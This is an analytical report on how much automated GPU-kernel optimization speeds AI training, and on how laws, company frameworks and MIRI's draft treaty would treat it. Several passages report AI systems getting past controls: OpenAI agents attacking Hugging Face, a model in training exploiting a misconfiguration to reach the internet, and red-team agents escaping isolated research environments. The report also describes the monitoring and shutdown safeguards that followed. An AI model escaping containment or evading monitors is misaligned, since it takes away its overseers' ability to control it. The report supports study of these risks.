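| 5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 10% | 18% | 20% |
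| 50% | 4.5% | 25% | 45% | 50% |

A 10x speedup of a kernel that takes up 5% of a training run's time saves about as much time as a 1.1x speedup of a kernel that takes up half.

### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve sped up an important matrix-multiplication kernel by 23%, which cut the training time of Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 1%. The gain came from a better way of dividing large multiplications into tiles. Since the announcement gives both the kernel's speedup and the run's saving, Amdahl's law can be solved for the kernel's share of the run:

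$$f = \frac{0.01}{1 - 1/1.23} \approx 0.053$$

The kernel took about 5.3% of the training time, so speeding it up could not have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve achieved nearly a fifth of this maximum saving.

"Sped up by 23%" could also mean that the kernel takes 23% less time, in which case f is 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the figure as an average improvement in kernel speed, which fits the first reading. Rounding matters more than this ambiguity, because if the true value of "1%" is between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share could be anywhere from 2.7% to 8%. An average over many matrix sizes may also weight them differently than a real training run does.

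FlashAttention had a much larger effect in 2022 because attention took up much more of the training time. It cut the training time of GPT-2 small by 43% compared with Megatron-LM. If the attention kernel was the only important difference, attention must have taken at least 43% of the original run. New kernels now improve on a better baseline. In a run that spends 20% of its time in attention, replacing FlashAttention-4 with a kernel 10.5% faster, AVO's best result, would save about 1.9% of the total time.

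Even a 1% saving on a $100 million training run is worth $1 million, and the company can usually reuse the faster kernel in its next run. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve also reduced the engineering time for kernel optimization from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

Google got a similar percentage gain without changing a kernel. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to Google's machines, and the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing. This is more computing than the Gemini kernel saved, unless training Gemini used over 70% of Google's computing.

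### Choosing which kernel to improve

Because the saving depends on f, a sensible search starts by measuring where the whole program spends its time. Zeng and colleagues built this into their system, which works on models that answer requests rather than on training. It ranks each part of a model by

$$\text{score} = \sum_p w_p\,\frac{t_p}{T_p}$$

Here t_p is the time the part takes in phase p, T_p is the length of that phase, and w_p is the phase's weight. The two phases are reading the user's text and writing the answer. Suppose attention takes 40% of the time in reading and 10% in writing, and the weights are 0.1 for reading and 0.9 for writing. Attention's score is then 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.13. A search based only on the reading phase would score it at 0.4, which is far too high.

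The ranking differs between models. Attention usually came first in Transformers, but a different component took most of the time in Mamba, which processes text without standard attention. A search that always began with attention would have wasted much of its budget.

Zeng and colleagues also test each new kernel in the full model and keep it only if the whole model speeds up by a set margin. This rules out kernels that, like the one for their image model, are faster only in isolation. With these precautions, their ten language models ran between 1.24 and 32.79 times as fast. However, the baseline was plain PyTorch, and the largest gains were on Mamba models that ran very inefficiently there. A company's own training code would have much less room for improvement.

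### How far small gains add up

Savings on different parts of a run multiply. If fifty changes each remove 1% of the time that remains, the run takes

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

of its original time. It is about 39% shorter, and the same chips can do 1.65 times as much training per month. For this to hold, the changes have to be independent, so that none of them undoes or duplicates another.

Repeated cuts of 1% also can't all come from one kernel. After AlphaEvolve's change, the matrix-multiplication kernel took about 4.4% of the shortened run, so a second 1% cut from the same kernel would require a further speedup of 1.29x. The third would require 1.41x, the fourth 1.69x and the fifth 3.15x. A sixth would be impossible, because the kernel would by then take less than 1% of the run. An automated search therefore has to keep moving to other kernels, and many of those take so little time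 that speeding them up would barely shorten the run.

The chip limits the total speedup. A run at 40% utilization can become at most 2.5 times as fast with the same arithmetic on the same chips, because it would then be at 100%. Ninety-one successive 1% cuts in running time would almost reach that limit. Real runs stop well short of it because some of their operations are memory-bound.

Developers can raise the limit on speed by switching to a number format with fewer bits, which the chip can process at a higher peak rate. A new generation of chips also creates opportunities for speedups, but much of the kernel work for those chips goes into regaining the utilization that old kernels lose on them.

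Communication between GPUs also limits the time that faster kernels can save. A large run divides a model or its training data among many GPUs, which have to exchange results at nearly every step. A faster matrix multiplication doesn't speed up this exchange. Engineers hide some of the delay by letting the GPUs communicate while they compute, but this overlap can make Amdahl's law too optimistic. If a training step needs 80 milliseconds of computation and 70 of communication, and the two overlap completely, the step takes 80 milliseconds. If better kernels cut the computation to 60 milliseconds, the step still takes 70, because the GPUs have to wait for the network. The step is only 10 milliseconds shorter, although computation takes 20 milliseconds less, and making the kernels even faster would not shorten it further.

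### A run of 10^22 FLOP on sixteen GPUs

Take a training run of 10^22 FLOP on sixteen H100s (both figures are limits in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues). An H100's peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic is about 990 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, the run takes

$$\frac{10^{22}}{16 \times 0.40 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.58 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 18 days. At 50% it takes about 15. Getting from 40% to 50% would require about 22 independent cuts of 1%, or a 2x speedup of kernels that together take 40% of the run.

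The run still takes 10^22 FLOP, so if the new kernels round numbers the same way as the old ones, the finished model should be about as capable. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU per hour, the cost falls from about $21,000 to $17,000.

The developer could instead use the improvement to train on fewer GPUs. Thirteen H100s at 50% utilization would finish in about the same 18 days that sixteen needed at 40%. Or the developer could keep all sixteen running for the full 18 days and do 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP, which would give a somewhat better model. The FLOP count rises in that case because the developer has chosen a larger run.

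### Evidence from Anthropic

The best-documented attempts to measure how much AI speeds up AI development concern Anthropic. They cover all kinds of research and engineering, of which kernel work is only a part.

The measurement closest to kernel work is a test in which Claude has to speed up a program that trains an AI model. In a June 2026 post on AI systems that help build their successors, Anthropic reported that the average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026.

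Because of Amdahl's law and the hardware limit, the 52x speedup can't carry over to a company's own training runs. If the fast version did the same arithmetic on the same hardware, the original program must have used less than 2% of the hardware's peak rate (100% / 52 = 1.9%). Under the same conditions, a training run already at 40% of the peak rate can gain at most 2.5x. The test shows that the models had become much better at optimizing code, but the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting program was.

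Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used economic models to estimate how much this increased a researcher's total output, and every model he tried put the increase at more than 2x (Kwa, 2026). He doesn't conclude that research went eight times as fast, because writing code is only part of a researcher's job. His estimates assume that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before AI agents wrote code. Others at METR disagree with his modeling.

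Lines of code are an especially poor measure of kernel work, because a short program that implements a better tiling rule may save more time than a kernel of several thousand lines.

#### METR's study

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on data that outsiders don't normally see. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's training compute, staffing, surveys and test results, including those for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment was staffed by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

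The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This is a change in the rate of progress, so it doesn't mean that the models are 1.9 times as capable or that training takes about half the time.

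Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on tasks with clear goals about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x, according to passages the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the result ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

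The estimated acceleration also depends partly on unreleased models. As thezvi concedes, someone who looked only at the public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. The estimate was 1.7x in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 and rose to 1.9x when newer internal models were added. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further limits that METR acknowledges. AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change since then.

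#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If AI contributed 80% of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9x figure, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, so the 80% doesn't apply to the whole year.

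Anthropic's employees estimated much larger gains for themselves. In informal polls, users of the newest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers this very weak evidence because people answered quickly and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Employees also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has so far done little fully autonomous work.

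Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that had been most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. He defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. Even METR could interpret much of the evidence in several ways.

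### What part kernels could have played

Neither Anthropic's figures nor METR's public findings isolate the contribution of kernels. The training-code test measures skill at optimization, the merged-code figure covers all software, and AECI measures the finished models. METR did see data on improvements in compute utilization, which would come closest to isolating that contribution, but its public summary only lists the topic.

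The direct contribution of faster kernels to the acceleration may have been fairly small. If Anthropic had used them to train larger models on the same chips, training FLOP would have grown faster. METR's finding on training compute makes this explanation unlikely, assuming METR counted compute in FLOP. Faster kernels could still have helped by making experiments cheaper or letting the company serve more customers.

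A kernel gain also happens only once, while AECI's 1.9x is a rate that has to be sustained. MIRI's verification report puts algorithmic progress at about 3x a year. At that rate, a 1% cut in training time equals about three days of algorithmic progress, and an increase in utilization from 40% to 50% equals about two and a half months. Doubling the rate would mean reaching 9x a year, which requires finding another 3x every year. Perfect kernels could make a run at 40% utilization 2.5x faster, but they couldn't repeat that gain the next year.

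This comparison leaves out the indirect effect on experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, so if each test takes less GPU time, they can run more of them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which research labor L and experiment compute C matter equally. The pace of discovery is then

$$R \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

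With the same number of researchers, kernels that let the chips run 25% more experiments would raise the pace of discovery by about 12% (a factor of √1.25). Unlike the gain in a single training run, this effect lasts as long as researchers keep using the faster kernels. It would be smaller if researchers need time to interpret each result, or if the experiments mostly use kernels that nobody has optimized.

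### Whether the gains sustain themselves

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, and it shortened the training of Gemini. This is a feedback loop, but a loop can be too weak to sustain itself. Suppose a first improvement g helps produce a second one that is r times as large, which helps produce a third in the same proportion. If r is less than 1, the total is

$$g + rg + r^2g + \dots = \frac{g}{1 - r}$$

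If g is 1% and r is 0.5, the total improvement levels off at 2%. If r is 1, each round adds another 1%. If r is above 1, each round adds more than the last until something limits the gains.

For kernels alone, r is probably far below 1. A 1% shorter training run lets the developer train on about 1% more compute, which would hardly make the next model better at writing kernels. Each kernel also becomes harder to improve as it approaches the chip's limit. Even a strong loop would end at that limit unless it also produced better algorithms or chips.

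The case for a stronger loop depends on AI speeding up research as a whole. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues that doubling the overall pace requires far more than doubling the output of researchers. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to make up the difference. Suppose algorithms used to supply a share a of all progress. They would then have to improve m times as fast, where

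$$am + (1 - a) = 2, \qquad m = 1 + \frac{1}{a}$$

If a is between one half and two thirds, m is between 2.5 and 3. This matches Cotra's estimate, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, the formula for R requires labor to rise by the square of the desired increase in R, so AI would have to make researchers 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this to about 10, because a company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster.

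Her estimate is close to the 12x that Anthropic's employees reported, but the agreement adds little support, because the polls are weak evidence and the estimate assumes that labor and compute matter equally. If compute mattered more, labor would have to rise further for the same result. The estimate also starts from METR's 2x, and starting from 1.3x would make the required increase in labor much smaller.

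By the same argument, an acceleration may not last. If ideas keep getting harder to find and the number of researchers grows at its old rate, AI's contribution has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks this is likely, and points out that naively extrapolating compounding progress leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would clearly stop progress over the next twelve months. But it has little confidence in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

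## What current laws and company commitments cover

The main laws on advanced AI in the European Union and the United States don't restrict research on kernels or compilers as such. The duties they impose depend on the size of a model's training run, the size of its developer and the risks the model poses. MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research directly, but it has no legal force. Of the rules now in use, the closest to covering automated kernel search are promises that AI companies have made and can change.

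### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI models and systems that companies put on the market. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system is put on the market. Developers of general-purpose models have to document their training, including the FLOP, time and energy used. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

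A faster kernel doesn't push a given training run over the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. It would show up in the documentation only as a shorter training time and perhaps lower energy use. The Act's research exemption is limited because developers of the largest models must also assess systemic risks that arise during development. An agent that escaped its developer's control while tuning kernels could therefore matter under the Act, even though the speedup itself would not.

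California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A startup that writes kernels but trains no model of this size has no duties under the law, however fast its kernels are. The law's strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has a similar revenue threshold. According to Lawfare, startups dispute whether such thresholds spare them the costs of compliance.

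Large developers in California have to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. The framework has to address catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Using an agent to tune the company's own kernels is internal use, so this provision comes closest to covering automated kernel search. But it covers only catastrophic risks, which don't include making an attention kernel run 10% faster.

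SB 53 also makes some company promises legally binding, because a large developer that breaks its published framework breaks the law. The company still decides much of what goes into that framework. Thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. So a promise in the main policy is not automatically enforceable in California.

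### Company thresholds for automated research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The table summarizes the wording of OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Anthropic's from February 2026 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

| Framework | Trigger | Consequence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, High level | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
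| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Critical level | The model can fully automate AI research, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | As above |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | AI can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-level research teams | A public report on the risks and the safeguards | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer |
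| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or can replace any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Better protection against theft, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use | Google's internal review bodies |

OpenAI's wording may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began replacing its framework in August 2026. In the breach that July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considers the original framework, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

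Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's February rewrite of its safety policy dropped a pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

None of these triggers mentions kernels. Automated kernel work counts most directly toward OpenAI's High level, because writing fast GPU code is part of a research engineer's job. An agent whose kernels run faster than FlashAttention-4 has shown this skill, but only in one specialty.

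Kernel optimization counts for little toward the triggers that measure the overall pace of AI progress. Perfect kernels could make a training run at 40% utilization 2.5 times as fast. Even if training took up all the time between two generations of models, that would fall well short of the fivefold speedup that OpenAI's trigger requires.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, allows a more exact comparison. Its trigger was a year with as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic measured progress by effective compute, which combines training FLOP with algorithmic gains, and put the average growth at about 35x a year. If a kernel gain counts as extra compute, a one-time gain of 2.5x equals

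$$12 \times \frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 35} \approx 3.1\ \text{months}$$

of progress at that rate. The trigger required an extra twelve months. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini's training equals about one day. A company could therefore automate all its kernel work without coming close to this threshold, unless the same AI systems also sped up the rest of its research.

### Late triggers and self-certification

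A trigger based on the pace of progress can only be met after progress has sped up. In its framework, OpenAI describes the fivefold speedup as a lagging indicator. The delay can be long. At Anthropic, the acceleration began about a year before METR published its estimate, in November 2026, that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as before. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. METR used a later period as its baseline, so its estimate doesn't show that Anthropic would have reached Google's threshold.

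The company also runs the tests, interprets them and decides what follows. Thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game, and worries that tests and audits may lack enforcement. Tbreak quotes Gina Neff, director of a technology research center at Cambridge, calling OpenAI's safety announcement in August "the case for safety by press release". She asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight.

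OpenAI has shown that a company can act before it is sure that a model has reached a threshold. On August 7, it determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. It then extended its monitoring to every run in which Astra used tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company did not conclude that the model met the Critical threshold until September 1, in *Path to Astra*. This is evidence against the objection that companies act too late. But a cybersecurity test can show directly that a model can break into a system, and it would be harder for a company to show early that a model was about to speed up its research fivefold.

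AI companies have also offered to let outsiders check their work. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had employee-like access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October. Thezvi welcomes this but thinks AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The evaluators can report what they find, but Anthropic still decides whether its policy requires a response.

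### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, and how much each pause limited kernel search depends heavily on its wording. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning "on our latest models intended for deployment", as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. This pause stopped one method of training models but didn't prevent anyone from using a finished model to write kernels.

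After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also paused inference (running an existing model) on its research clusters for runs that could execute code, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. This would have affected some kernel agents, which have to execute code to test and time their kernels.

The second pause followed a September incident in which a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training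 of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

A model uses tools when it calls other programs, such as a compiler or a profiler. An agent like NVIDIA's AVO does this throughout its search. During the pause, which covered tool use, OpenAI could not have run a similar agent on its most capable models, though it could have if the pause had applied only to training.

Some automated optimization would still have been possible:

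- **Less capable models.** The pause covered only the most capable ones, though weaker models fell short of the experts in D2K-Bench.
- **Searches in which the model only writes text.** In an evolutionary system, an ordinary program compiles and times the kernels, so the model itself may call no tools. "Defined broadly" may cover this arrangement, but the wording doesn't settle it.
- **Autotuners without a language model.** The genetic algorithm in NVIDIA's CompileIQ involves neither training nor inference.
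- **Kernels that already exist.** The pause restricted how OpenAI used its models, not what it did with their earlier results.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on October 1, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's syndicated report, *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, dates the incident to September 2, but an 11-day pause fits the more commonly reported date of September 20.

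OpenAI decided when the pause would end. Before resuming frontier training, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped some of the isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. It also cut off internet access for frontier training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found further weaknesses earlier in the year. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

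In November, OpenAI described more permanent safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a training run stops automatically if monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI also monitors internal use of Codex, its coding agent, for dangerous behavior. An agent that found a much faster kernel would therefore give the monitors no reason to step in.

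### Anthropic's waiting period

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a rule on automated research. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this and the company's other new steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

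Whether the rule covers a kernel search depends on how Anthropic describes the search's purpose, since a faster kernel doesn't in itself make a model more capable. Anthropic could start a search to cut the cost of serving customers and later use the resulting kernel in training. The search's stated purpose would be outside the rule, even though the kernel helped build the next model.

If a company finishes a frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait keeps each new model out of this research for about 12% of the time until the next one arrives. The legal minimum Amodei wants, 60 to 90 days, would raise that to 50 to 75%. The company can keep using its previous model during the wait, so it loses only the new model's advantage. For kernels that advantage may be small, because compiling and measuring can take up most of the search time.

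Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei did this to improve safeguards, not because of an incident. The delay doesn't by itself stop kernel work, and any speedups found in the meantime would shorten the January run. But Anthropic has moved staff from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams to safety and security, which may slow kernel work.

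Michael Sellitto, an Anthropic policy executive, acknowledged that there would need to be a way to verify the waiting period, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026). An inspector would have to know when training ended, which model did later work and what that work was for.

### Proposals to slow automated AI development

Anthropic's rule followed several months of calls to slow down automated research. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by Willison). By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed the statement, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and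 Meta*).

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, but it commits them to nothing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories wanted governments to have the option of slowing development later, because no company or country can do it alone. They did not ask for a stop or a pause. "Automated AI development" could easily include kernel search, but the request is for tools to slow development, which don't yet exist, so it does not distinguish between kinds of research.

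In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, and that companies should pursue such self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and coordination with other governments, including China's. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI soon promised the same.

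Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the Anthropic CEO's call for a slowdown but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A developer that withheld a model could still use it to write GPU kernels.

President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment, on September 29. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NVIDIA's signature is relevant here because the company writes both compilers and automated kernel-search systems, but the reported terms don't address which research companies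 may automate.

International commitments are weaker still. In late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with another exchange due by November. Neither restricts research. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

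#### Amodei's draft law and OpenAI's capability limits

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced Anthropic's waiting period, also outlines a possible law for companies at or near the frontier. Besides the longer waiting period, the law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also block companies from training or deploying more capable models unless safety and security had improved to match. It would cover internal use as well as public release, so it could apply to a company's own kernel agents.

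Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) criticizes Amodei and quotes the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, who argues that a regulator with this much power would be a single point of failure and that costly rules would help established companies keep out competitors. Limiting the law to frontier companies partly addresses the concern about competition, but leaves out kernel developers that train no frontier models. According to Punto Informatico, the new Democratic majority in Congress may improve the chances of a law, though Trump could veto it.

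OpenAI proposed a different approach around the same time. Companies would agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

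Here p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. If the model gave each of the N correct tokens a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4.

OpenAI's proposal limits what a company builds and sets no limit on how efficiently it builds it. A faster kernel with the same rounding leaves perplexity about the same, so it would matter under the proposal only if the developer used the saved time to train a better model.

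According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the measure, perplexity, is also hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

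## Which kernel work a proposed research ban would cover

MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research by subject, which current laws and company commitments do not do. It would also limit training, and both restrictions affect how the agreement would treat a faster kernel.

Article IV of the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would require member states to forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. This limit could affect a company that used reinforcement learning to make an existing model better at writing kernels, but not one that ran an agent like NVIDIA's AVO, which uses a finished model.

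The draft counts either the total number of operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. An 8-bit multiplication therefore counts as a full operation, so developers couldn't lower their count by using fewer bits.

### Article VIII

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification" of the agreement (ASI is artificial superintelligence). It lists four categories:

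- improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI that would make models much more capable, bringing them closer to superintelligence, or would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems"
- distributed training methods that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and training methods optimized to evade the FLOP thresholds
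- advances in making AI chips or their components
- the design of "more performant or more efficient AI chips"

Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation, stays unrestricted if it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities.

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would classify restricted research as either controlled, which states would monitor, or prohibited, which they would forbid. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls the second class "banned". The draft gives no test for telling the classes apart, so a kernel project that fell under Article VIII might have to stop or might only have to open its work to monitors.

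The division could also change the categories, for instance when a researcher asks about a borderline project. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the agreement's technical body could change them immediately for thirty days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to the change.

Scher and colleagues published a shorter version in July 2026, in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI. It has the same thresholds and reasons for restricting research, but no new wording of Article VIII, because it refers readers to the November 2025 text for the articles themselves. The edits are small. One heading now has "prohibiting research" instead of "banning research", and a passage that attributed AI progress to better algorithms and "scaling the number of operations used" now has "scaling computing power" as the second cause. The new phrase is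 looser, since computing power could mean chips as well as operations, but it comes from an explanatory passage and can't settle what the article means.

### FLOP, chip-hours or money

Article VIII doesn't mention kernels or compilers. Its title is "AI Algorithms and Hardware", and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 also names advances in algorithms and hardware as the reasons dangerous models become easier to train. A kernel isn't hardware, and it usually isn't a new learning algorithm.

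The nearest clause is the one about dramatically reducing computational resources, a term the draft leaves undefined. It could mean FLOP, chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours they run) or money. These come apart quickly, as four changes to the same training run illustrate:

| Change | FLOP as the draft counts them | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better kernels raise utilization from 40% to 50% | No change | 20% less | 20% less |
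| 8-bit arithmetic replaces 16-bit, at the same utilization | No change | 50% less | 50% less |
| A new model design needs a third of the operations | 67% less | 67% less | 67% less |
| The rental price of chips falls by a third | No change | No change | 33% less |

If the ban measured savings in money, it would also cover kernels that save power but not time. A kernel that takes 11 milliseconds at 250 watts uses 2.75 joules, while one that takes 10 milliseconds at 300 watts uses 3. The slower kernel uses less electricity but more chip time, so it would count as a saving only if the electricity saved costs more than the extra chip time.

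Several passages support the FLOP interpretation. The thresholds that Article VIII is meant to protect are set in FLOP. In their notes on the training limits, Scher and colleagues use "computational resources" almost interchangeably with the number of operations, and they explain that the research ban has to stop capabilities from advancing "even when holding the amount of training FLOP constant".

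The argument for chip-hours rests more on the agreement's purpose. One concern in the same notes is that someone could train dangerous models "with a small number of AI chips", and better kernels reduce the number of chips a training run needs. Scher and colleagues also defined FLOP carefully in Article II but didn't use the term here. Money is the measure with the least support, because the clause is about computing and a fall in rental prices isn't research.

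The ban proposed in the commentary is broader than the one in the clause. It covers "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", without the qualifier "dramatically", so it could include any kernel that shortens a training run. But the same sentence equates this research with "algorithmic progress", which normally refers to reducing the FLOP needed for training.

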